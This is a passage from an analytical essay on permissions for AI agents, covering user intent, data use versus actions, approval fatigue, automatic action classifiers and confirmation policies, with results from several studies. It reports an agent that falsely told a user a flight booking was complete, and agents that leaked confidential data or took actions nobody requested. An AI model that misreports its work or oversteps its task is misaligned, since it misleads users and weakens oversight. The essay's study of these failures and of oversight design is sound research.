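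### Whether disagreement is a security matter

Disagreement can count as a security matter because the purpose of authorization is to make a system follow its owner's wishes. If a setting records something the owner didn't mean, software that enforces it perfectly can still do what the owner would have forbidden. The buyer who received Robb's address could have misused it as easily as someone who had stolen it.

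Wang, Li and Tian defend this view most fully in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026). They argue that intent can come only from the human, and that even a perfect model can't infer a preference if the information is missing. An action may seem relevant to a task and still cross a boundary the user never stated. They also criticise "always allow" options for silently widening what a system trusts.

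From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that users' own rules and approvals are more reliable than a model's guess about what they want, because no one has to infer anything. The keyboard sale doesn't fit this conclusion well. Robb stated his permission directly, and software could check it without guesswork, but it didn't match his wishes. Robb himself had to infer from the words "Allow Always" what Muse would be free to do, and he got it wrong.

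Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also expects more than a recorded "yes". Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how the product uses their personal data. A permission whose scope users can't understand would not meet that standard. However, the statement applies to Britain and is not a ruling on what happened in Toronto.

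The main opposing argument is that a security policy has to exist before the act. Software can block an action only if a rule already distinguishes it from permitted ones. If a user's later displeasure could turn a permitted action into a breach, no developer could build a compliant system and no auditor could check one. Users could also exploit such a rule. Someone whose ticket became cheaper the next day could claim never to have wanted it, and the airline would bear the loss despite having accepted a valid order. On this view, Singleton's denial of a breach makes sense, and so does defining violations by written policy, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does.

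This argument is convincing for individual actions, but it doesn't excuse a misleading permission, because the permission also exists before the act and a developer can test it. The developer could show people the "Allow Always" prompt and ask which of ten sample messages they think it covers. If most of them leave out the message that gives a buyer their home address, the prompt has a security defect, because it leads people to grant access they don't intend to. The developer can find that defect before any buyer sets out, without counting a user's disappointment as a breach.

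By this standard, the 6 a.m. flight is not a security matter, because the user understood that the agent could buy any ticket under $250 and just disliked its choice. Robb's case probably is one, though we can't tell from a single misunderstanding how many other people would read the prompt as he did. Robb says that Meta intends to make the prompt clearer. If he is right, the company seems to accept that people can misread it, even though it denies any breach.

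### Limits, learned preferences and questions

The best time to set a limit is before the task begins. Robb later made a rule that Muse must check with him before agreeing to a pickup. The rule is only one sentence long, and he might have set it on the first day if the permission prompt had shown him the reply template with his address filled in. That example would have been far more informative than the phrase "Marketplace messages".

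However, a rule typed into a conversation works only if the model follows it. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 21 agent products they examined let users specify rules. Products tend to accept these rules in ordinary language and rely on the model to comply. Wang and colleagues liken this to asking the agent to promise to behave. Muse answered Robb's new rule with such a promise. If the software around the model held back every message containing the address until Robb approved it, the rule would be enforced even when the model ignored it.

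Formal rules that software can enforce are too difficult for most users to write, and language models cannot yet write them reliably. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose automatically written rules covered only about 71 per cent of the necessary constraints.

Products also need a way to narrow an agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues found that repeated "always allow" clicks widen an agent's scope, and that no product they examined had a principled way to narrow it again. Meta now lets Muse's users choose how long some permissions last. An expiry date helps with permissions people have forgotten, but it probably wouldn't have helped Robb, whose buyer arrived within a day.

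An agent could learn what its user would want. Wu and colleagues built a model that uses a user's earlier choices and those of similar users to predict the user's decisions about data permissions. Its predictions were correct 85.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent without any history from the user, and adding the user's decisions on one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 per cent.

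Muse probably had little or no record of how Robb felt about visitors, so his history would not have helped much. Other people's preferences might have helped, since a developer who doesn't know Robb can guess that most sellers want to hear about a visit before a stranger arrives. But predicting that a user would agree is not the same as getting their consent. Predictions that are wrong 15 times in 100 are good enough for choosing between flight times, but not for giving out home addresses.

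The remaining option is to ask the user first, which makes most sense for actions that commit the user to something. Suppose an agent sends 40 messages while selling a keyboard, and two of them accept an offer or arrange a visit. If it asks only about those two, the user can ignore the other 38 and still control the decisions most likely to matter. If the agent had told Robb the price, address and time and asked for his approval, he could have refused the offer, or said he would be out that evening so that the buyer could come another day.

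## How unwanted data use differs from unwanted action

During the keyboard sale, Muse gave a stranger Robb's home address and agreed to a visit that evening. Robb could have objected to what Muse shared without objecting to what it agreed to, or the reverse. He might have welcomed a meeting in a café but not wanted to give out his address, or not cared who knew his address but still refused the price. Wu and colleagues call an agent's use of data and its actions in the world "distinct" and say they need "tailored treatment". They give no argument for this and limit their own work to data.

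Data use means reading, inferring, storing or passing on information about someone. An action changes something outside the agent, such as a bank balance, a reservation or a file.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) makes a similar division between two main risks. *Rogue actions* are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, such as an accidental purchase on a confusing website. *Sensitive data disclosure* is the improper revelation of private or confidential information, for example when an attacker tricks an agent into visiting a web address that contains the user's secrets. The division still needs justification because the paper treats it as obvious.

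### What a permission has to specify

The best argument for treating unwanted data use and unwanted action separately is that judging them requires different facts. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the item, the recipient and the purpose, as when an agent gives an airline the user's date of birth so that it can issue a ticket. For an action, it depends on the tool, its target and its parameters, as when an agent uses a payment tool to pay the airline $230 for a seat on 12 March.

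Suppose the user permits the agent only to pay the airline up to $250 for a flight to Boston on that date. The agent can obey this and still send the user's passport number with the payment. If the user instead permits the agent only to give the airline a name, a date of birth and a card token for a booking, it can still buy a seat on the wrong day. Stricter versions of these permissions wouldn't help. Lowering the spending limit to $150 doesn't protect the passport number, and withholding the date of birth prevents good bookings as well as bad ones.

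Unwanted data use mostly threatens confidentiality, while unwanted actions mostly threaten integrity and sometimes availability. Some actions also threaten confidentiality, as when an agent exposes data by changing a folder's sharing settings. The distinction still affects which safeguards work, because a backup can restore deleted data but cannot undo a disclosure.

### Undoing the harm, and who suffers it

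Reversibility is a weaker reason for the division. Díaz and colleagues call the damage from disclosure "often irreversible", but some actions can't be undone either, such as the gym agent's cancellation, and a bank can replace a leaked card number. The paper is also inconsistent on this point. It recommends explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible steps, but none of its examples (large deletions, significant financial transactions and changes to security settings) is a disclosure.

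Users are more likely to notice an unwanted action than an unwanted use of their data. A ticket for the wrong day arrives by email, and an unwanted purchase appears on the card statement, but the user sees no sign that a travel company has stored their passport number. If someone misuses the number a year later, the user will probably not connect the fraud with the flight booking. Users who rely on noticing bad results will therefore correct an agent's actions more often than its use of data.

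Both kinds of mismatch can harm people other than the user, such as the buyer who waited outside Robb's building. With unwanted data use, the person at risk is often the one the data is about. For example, an airline profile may contain a companion's date of birth, and the companion might not agree to share it even if the user does.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that many researchers now apply to agents. In this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist what a patient said about an illness, but may not tell the patient's employer.

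Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or legal duty). In the Boston booking, the user sends a date of birth through the agent, the airline receives it, the passenger is the subject, and the condition is that the airline will use it to issue the ticket. Changing one parameter can make the flow improper. The same date of birth shouldn't go to an advertiser, and the airline shouldn't use it to decide how much to charge. The setting also matters, since providing a passport number is normal for a flight to London but not required for one to Boston.

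The theory doesn't help judge the agent's choice of flight, because norms about information don't determine whether $245 is too much or a 6 a.m. departure is too early. This supports Wu and colleagues' claim that actions need to be treated separately from data use.

General norms can also differ from what a particular user wants. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave each of 300 people one of six invented situations and some private information, and asked them to write a message or post. Participants disclosed 26.5 per cent of the items that were sensitive under general norms, but only 15.7 per cent of the items that they themselves rated as harmful to disclose. The gap was widest in the situation of a book editor posting literary news, where the figures were 23 and 2 per cent. An agent that strictly enforced general norms would often block messages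 that its user is happy to send.

Users judge the harm of sharing information less reliably when it is about someone else. Participants rated revealing their own money troubles to colleagues, or their own travel plans on Facebook, as quite harmful. They were less worried about a therapist's post describing a patient's recovery, though the patient might see it very differently. An agent should therefore give most weight to the user's preference when the information is about the user. For other people's data, it should rely on the general norm, because it usually can't ask them.

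### The flight booking, cause by cause

Each of the three causes can produce either kind of mismatch:

| Cause | Unwanted data use | Unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A travel tool's description calls for a passport number, and the agent sends it for a domestic flight | Text in a fare listing instructs the agent to add $60 of insurance, and the agent buys it |
| Error | The agent takes the companion's record from the airline profile and sends her date of birth | The agent books 21 March instead of 12 March |
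| Disagreement | The agent reads the phone's GPS to find the departure city, and the user would rather have typed it in | The agent buys the 6 a.m. flight, and the user would have paid $50 more to leave at 11 |

A rule against giving travel tools passport numbers for domestic flights would prevent the disclosure in the top row, but the agent could still buy insurance, since that may require only information the airline already has. Banning extras would prevent the insurance purchase without stopping the agent from sharing the passport number. Reading the GPS location changes nothing outside the agent, so a system that checks only changes would never examine it.

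The companion's date of birth is a harder case. A permission to give the airline "date of birth, for booking" covers the mistaken disclosure, because the type, recipient and purpose are as the user intended and only the subject, the person the data is about, is wrong. Wu and colleagues' software describes each request by the user's query, the tool and the type of data, so it catches this mistake only when the type identifies the person, as "Child Name" does. Contextual integrity treats the subject as a separate parameter, so a permission modelled on it could specify whose date of birth the agent may send.

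In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) classifies an agent's unrequested phone call to the airport as action overreach and its reading of bank transactions to help with a trip budget as data overreach.

### When one tool call is both

One objection to this distinction is that many tool calls are both actions and uses of data. Sending an email, for example, also discloses its contents. In the companion's case, using the wrong record probably also results in a ticket in the wrong name.

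Google's examples support this objection. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to "email Mike about the project update", picks the wrong Mike and shares sensitive information with him. They list this under rogue actions, although the harm is a disclosure. Google's *Chrome Security*, a post about its browser, counts the theft of sensitive data among an agent's "unwanted actions". Google's later *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a rogue action as any operation that doesn't match the user's intent, which would include almost every disclosure an agent makes through a tool. The two risks overlap because disclosure is a loss to the user that an agent's rogue action can cause.

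The objection shows that tool calls can't be sorted into two separate categories, but a developer can still ask what each call will change and what information it will pass to whom. Either answer can be bad while the other is fine. An agent that sends the right report to the right Maria, but attaches a salary list, has taken the right action with the wrong data. If an agent sends a public brochure to 4,000 customers instead of one, it has done something its user didn't want, even though it revealed nothing.

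Yan's permission software labels each tool by the type of action and, separately, by the sensitivity of the data. A tool that reads bank records is labeled as harmless in its action (reading) but sensitive in its data (financial). If several rules apply to a call, the software applies the strictest one, so permission to read doesn't override a ban on using financial data.

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a test which shows that the two questions can have different answers in practice. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker present, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds. They scored whether an agent did the task correctly separately from whether it handled the data safely. The safety criteria covered five kinds of failure:

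- not recognising that data is sensitive, such as a password
- sending information to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit rule about data
- retrieving or sharing more than the task needs
- using systems or records outside the task

In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did everything the task required in all ten attempts, but none of those attempts was fully safe. The third model never revealed the confidential information, though it was slightly less accurate on the task. A test that measured only whether the customer got a correct delivery update would have ranked the models in the wrong order for a company that needs to protect confidential information.

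Some errors in the test involved both unwanted action and unwanted data use. In several runs, agents guessed Maria Rodriguez's email address instead of looking it up, and six times they wrote to an address at angsana.com when the company's domain was angsanacapital.com. Rodriguez didn't get those emails, and in a live system the owner of angsana.com could have received them.

The grid also oversimplifies the flight booking. The agent had the user's passport number, date of birth and card number, and had to book a flight and add it to a calendar that other people could see. In one run, it pressed the payment button and reported a payment confirmation that the web page did not show. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and flight times, and told the user that the booking was complete. The events falsely recorded a trip. Other people could also have learned from them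 when the user planned to be away, a separate problem that would have been worse if the booking had been real.

### How often agents leak, and whether people notice

None of the three models in the joint test was reliable. Between 15.0 and 58.3 per cent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running them. Most failures were partial, and agents met 80 to 100 per cent of the individual safety criteria that applied. Agents generally recognised passwords and access keys as sensitive. They did worse when a customer pressed them or when the context was less clear, such as when they had to turn internal support tickets into a public help page.

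An agent can also score well on safety because it is bad at the task. An agent that never sends an email can't leak a secret in it. Baek and colleagues excluded criteria that an agent never got far enough to meet or break. In one set of runs, these made up 19.1 per cent of the safety criteria. A more capable agent that finishes more tasks will have more opportunities to leak secrets.

The exact figures are uncertain. On Singapore's six tasks, the same model was fully correct and safe in 58.3 per cent of the Singapore institute's runs but only 35.0 per cent of the Korean institute's, and the two had built their test systems independently. Another language model played the user and sometimes invented details, such as a flight confirmation number that the agent couldn't verify. But both institutes found that agents leak data during ordinary work, even when no one attacks them.

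Users could in theory catch such leaks by reading a message before it goes out. Zhang, Guo and Li tested this in 2024. Participants wrote their own message, then saw one from an agent and chose the one they preferred or said both were good. The researchers didn't mention privacy until after this choice. They also picked agent messages that disclosed every item on a list of sensitive information, so the study measures how well people notice leaks, not how often agents cause them.

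Disclosure of the items that participants considered harmful was 15.7 per cent in their own drafts. It rose to 38.4 per cent when the researchers instead counted the agent's message for participants who clearly preferred it, and to 55.0 per cent when they also did so for those who said both were good. The higher figure is probably closer to real use, where the agent's draft is already on the screen and a user with no objection will send it.

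Only 28.3 per cent of participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Many others judged the messages on tone or wording. Yet 63.7 per cent said they would rather review an agent's message than have it sent automatically, even though review had just failed to prevent a leak for many of them. The agents used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date. Newer models may leak less, but they also write better, which may make their leaks harder to notice.

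### What people allow an agent to share

In Wu and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the questions were explicitly about privacy. Each of the 205 participants answered 20 questions about whether an imaginary assistant could share certain data with a tool. They could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again. Five of the 20 questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

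Even so, 97.0 per cent of participants shared unneeded data at least once, and none gave the right permissions throughout. They seem to have overshared mainly because they couldn't tell what a task required. They shared an unneeded item about 78 per cent of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, but refused 62.5 per cent of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A malicious travel tool therefore has a good chance of getting a passport number if it can make the request look like part of the booking.

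Participants were more careful with obviously sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld passport information in 54.0 per cent of requests, although a tool may need it to confirm someone's identity. Permissions also varied by subject. When the task needed the data, participants chose "always share" 55.6 per cent of the time for entertainment, 36.0 per cent for travel and 22.2 per cent for finance. Even within travel, they were much more willing to give access to a calendar than to a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

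### How well software can predict those permissions

Wu and colleagues' predictor uses a user's past choices, age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. The researchers tested it on held-out questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Requests it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "share" | 69.3% | all |
| Predictor with no history from the user | 66.9% | all |
| Predictor with history from 1 to 4 queries | 77.7% | all |
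| Predictor with full history | 85.1% | all |
| Predictor with full history, confident answers only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

The top row is calculated from the paper's data, not reported in it. Of the 7,563 decisions, 5,244 were "always share", so a program that shares everything would be slightly more accurate than the predictor without any history. That program would be useless for protecting privacy, but the comparison shows that the predictor's 66.9 per cent accuracy is not evidence of much understanding of a new user. History improves the predictor's accuracy by a fairly large amount.

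The predictor reaches the 94.4 per cent figure only by leaving 74.1 per cent of requests undecided, so the user would still have to answer about three in four.

Wu and colleagues also report a precision of 92.8 per cent across all requests, not just the confident quarter, meaning that users had agreed to share in 92.8 per cent of the cases where the predictor chose "share". That figure is high partly because most of the users' answers were "share". The false-positive rate is more informative for someone who wants to keep data private. The predictor would have shared the data in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the user had chosen "never", or about 350 of 2,319 refusals.

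Accuracy also varied by type of data. It was 95.5 per cent for a travel destination, 75.9 per cent for an itinerary and 59.1 per cent for payment details, where the predictor usually withheld data that the user would have shared. An agent that relied on these predictions to book flights would therefore often misjudge whether the user was willing to share payment details.

The test also left out every answer in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. On average, those made up more than half of the answers about data that the task needed. The predictor's 85.1 per cent accuracy therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to settle permanently, which are probably easier to predict. The predictor can still be useful, since an assistant that correctly handles even a quarter of requests saves its user some work.

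### Whether preferences about actions are as predictable

Unwanted actions may be harder to predict than unwanted data use. A passport number is the same on every trip, so a user's earlier decisions about it remain relevant. But whether the user wants an 11 a.m. flight depends on the price difference, the time of the meeting in Boston and how tired they are that week. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A predictor given only the request, the tool and the type of data lacks most of this information.

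Timing also matters more for actions. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats the problem as predicting at each step whether the user will intervene now, given everything the agent has done so far. Predicting an intervention too early counts as a false alarm. The predictor in Wu and colleagues' test only had to decide whether the user would share an item.

But permissions for actions follow some patterns that permissions for data don't. Someone who lets an agent spend $200 on a flight will usually let it spend $150 on the same flight, while permission to share a home address reveals little about whether they would share a diagnosis. General attitudes may also help predict what a user would allow. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults, found that willingness to delegate varied by area of life, much as data permissions did in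 Wu and colleagues' survey. People were more willing if they trusted the AI, had used it for that task before or expected to save money, and less willing if they feared losing personal fulfilment. The survey didn't test a predictor based on these factors. Many participants also wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final decision, so a yes-or-no prediction would miss part of what they wanted.

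Yan's study allows a small direct comparison. Thirty-five participants each set four standing rules for an agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. For private information, 12 of the 35 decided in advance by choosing "allow" or "never", and ten of those chose "never". For the three kinds of action, participants decided in advance in only 14 of 105 rules. People seem more willing to decide in advance about data than about actions, at least when they want to refuse access.

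This doesn't mean an outsider could guess their choices more easily. Another 34 participants in the same study approved or refused each step as it came up, and seven of the steps went beyond the task. Always guessing the majority's choice would have been right 65 per cent of the time for the two steps that involved private data and 73 per cent for the other five. Without the phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved, the second figure drops to 69 per cent. With so few steps, the difference may be due to the particular ones Yan chose.

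A fair comparison would give the same people requests about data use and about actions, and test one predictor on both, with the majority's choice as the baseline. It would also have to include cases where people want the agent to ask. In Yan's study, people chose this in 91 of the 105 rules about actions, so testing a predictor only on firm answers would leave out most of what it needs to learn.

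## Asking the user for permission

Most participants in Yan's experiment wanted the agent to ask before it acted. Software can get a user's permission in four ways. It can ask once, when the user installs the agent or connects an account, or show a permission prompt, which the user must answer before a particular step runs. It can also confine the agent to a fixed scope, such as one folder, or apply rules written in advance.

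### Four arrangements and how they fail

Asking for permission at installation works for a phone app because its developer can predict what the app will need. An agent's user connects an inbox, a calendar and a payment card on the first day, before anyone knows what the tasks will be, so the permission has to cover any task that might arise. An agent that needed the inbox once, to find a booking reference in March, can still read it in July. Robb's "Allow Always" for Muse had the same weakness.

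A step prompt comes at a better time. The agent has already chosen the flight, the fare and the card, so the user can judge an actual payment. But there can be too many prompts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a programmer asks Claude Code to reorganise an application's login code, and that one request can set off dozens of prompts for file changes, commands and network calls.

They argue that no design can move all these decisions to the start. An agent has to revise its plan as it finds new sub-goals and as websites and files change. Users therefore tend to grant overly broad permissions when asked early, and too many permissions when asked late.

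A fixed scope avoids both problems for part of the work. If the user lets the agent read anything in one project folder, ordinary software can check each file access instantly, without interpreting the request. But many tasks require something outside the folder, such as a download or a shared library, and then the agent either fails or gets a wider scope. The programming agent Aider has no sandbox, which Wang and colleagues consider prone to incidents, while Codex's container without network access is safe but obstructive. Only two of the products they examined offer any way to narrow a scope again.

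Written rules can be more precise than a folder boundary, but many decisions depend on facts that no rule contains. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command to delete every `.tmp` file in a project. Such files are usually disposable, but whether this user needs them depends on how the project works. A rule in plain English, like the one Robb gave Muse, also works only if the model follows it.

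### Effort against protection

Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 deployed agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin, as they stood in April 2026. Sixteen had scope settings, 15 asked for approval at run time and 14 accepted written policies, so the average system combined about two of these methods.

They argue that each arrangement trades the user's effort against protection. Approval at run time protects strongly, because no sensitive step runs without consent, but it requires the most attention. Scope settings take moderate effort and give moderate protection, and they tend to widen. Policies can protect well if they are formal, but most people can't write formal policies. The researchers estimated effort and protection by judgement and did not measure them.

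The argument is convincing for scope settings and policies, but less so for prompts. A prompt that the user approves without reading gives no more protection than no prompt, and it still requires a click. Wang and colleagues recognize this, and compare agents' prompts to the browser security warnings that most people once dismissed unread. If users read prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows, then beyond some number each extra prompt adds effort and reduces protection.

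They also treat the popularity of these arrangements as evidence that human participation is more reliable than a model's judgement, since none of the 21 systems relied on a model to decide whether an action matched the user's intent. That evidence was soon out of date. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June. Claude and Codex asked the user by default, but both also appeared to use a model to review actions. By August, Anthropic was making such a reviewer the default in Claude Code.

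Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode didn't let users approve in advance any of the actions that its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research prototypes, and none fully combined low effort for the user, formally precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model.

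### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) provides the largest set of figures on how people answer permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't settle the matter. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, and f the share of harmless ones that they refuse. Then

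refusal rate = d × h + (1 − d) × f

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of prompts. A user who reads nothing and refuses three prompts in 100 at random approves 97 per cent, which matches Anthropic's figure, but stops only 3 per cent of the dangerous commands. A high approval rate is therefore possible whether users review prompts carefully or not at all.

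Users' settings are better evidence of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when people must answer many prompts, because they show what people do to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

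The 97 per cent figure excludes people who have used these settings to switch prompts off, since they no longer answer any.

### The planted commands

To measure h directly, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. A research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

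Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a separate model that reviews actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
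| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two cells follow from the totals. Requiring approval from both the human and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so human approval adds almost nothing to the automatic check for commands like these.

The experiment probably made the testers look worse than ordinary users. They had no files or project of their own to protect. They were working in a controlled or isolated environment, where 82.2 per cent of practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they were more likely to grant permission. Paid testers may also want to finish quickly.

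Other features of the test should have made the danger easier to spot. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, while a real error can look routine. In the `$HOME` deletions, for example, the harm depended on a variable's value. The command may also have had little to do with the tester's task, which could have made testers more careful, since 63.6 per cent of the practitioners said they check unexpected requests more carefully.

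The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may partly reflect which users reached the fiftieth prompt, because those who approve everything immediately get there sooner than those who read. Planting several commands at random positions in each session would show whether the same person becomes less careful.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the article announced that the classifier would replace prompts by default. The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11 per cent. He wants independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

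The gap is wide enough to remain even if much of this criticism is right. If people working on their own projects were three times as careful as the testers, they would stop about 41 per cent of such commands, less than half the share the classifier stops. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to other users, and certainly not to someone who approves two purchases a month.

### Fatigue in independent studies

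*Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7 per cent) believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because it was self-reported. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting. Another said clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

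In the same survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, removing the prompts for reading harmless files might lead users to give the remaining prompts more attention.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code, so a developer can read every line and miss it.

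Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more prompts. These survey answers can't show cause, but they give little reason to expect that warning people about agents will make them read prompts.

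Developers who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a concrete change gives people something to check. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), most prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

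That study traced 105 of 290 incident reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31, the permission prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups. Better wording could have helped in the 31 cases, but in most of the others there was no prompt to improve.

Fatigue also makes users' past decisions a less reliable guide to their preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, and a permission predictor like that of Wu and colleagues would learn to overshare if it were trained on approvals from tired users.

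### Rules that lead back to a prompt

Letting people write their own rules in advance might reduce the number of prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Who decides | Participants | Average number of prompts | Extra actions blocked |
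|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allows some and refers the rest to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least, mostly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which meant participants still had to decide at a prompt. Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and standing "allow" rules let through the other 15.

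Participants who set rules approved 67 per cent of the extra actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed each action individually. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the hard part was over, but Yan did not test any explanation. The rules also didn't reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

This is one small simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Blocking fewer extra actions is not always worse for the user, because a step that a user knowingly approves is no longer unauthorized. Everyone in the rules group who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it. But 17 of 29 also agreed to let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

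The middle row suggests that an automatic check can catch every extra action and still let many through if it leaves the decision to the user. The model referred all seven extra actions to the user, and users then approved 46 per cent.

### Plans and single steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. People may judge better when they can see a whole course of action. A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the task, and the user knows more about the task than about the safety of a shell command.

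The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues also fits this reading. Sixty-five per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

But users may reject even a safe plan because they want a different design, and rejecting it wastes little because no work has started. Plans may also contain something objectionable far more often than single commands do. By the earlier formula, a higher d could raise the refusal rate with no improvement in h.

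An experiment could separate these explanations. Programmers working on their own code would see the same harmful step, such as a deletion outside the project, either as one line in a plan or as a separate prompt. Others would see a harmless version in the same place. If plans improve judgement, people shown plans should refuse the harmful version more often than people shown prompts, without also refusing the harmless one more often. The researchers would also need to vary how many plans or prompts came before, since people may pay no more attention to the fiftieth plan of the day than to the fiftieth prompt.

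Even if approving a plan works better than approving each action, it can't catch problems nobody knows about yet. A plan to clear out an old test copy would have looked right to the developer whose copy contained 614 links to live files. A sensible combination would have the user approve the plan once and the agent prompt only when it departs from the plan or reaches a step it can't undo. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

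A permission prompt could also let the user refuse either a single action or the whole approach, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. If the user refuses only one delete command, an agent trying to finish its task may try another command with the same effect. Refusing the approach would rule out both commands.

### Confirmations the model seeks

The arrangements described so far let software outside the model decide when to ask, but developers also train models to stop and ask on their own. OpenAI trained the 2025 version of Operator, its browser agent, to ask for confirmation before finalising transactions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI puts a confirmation policy in the system message, so it can change the policy quickly without retraining the model. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can add their own.

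OpenAI's system card scores how well models follow such policies when they operate a computer:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

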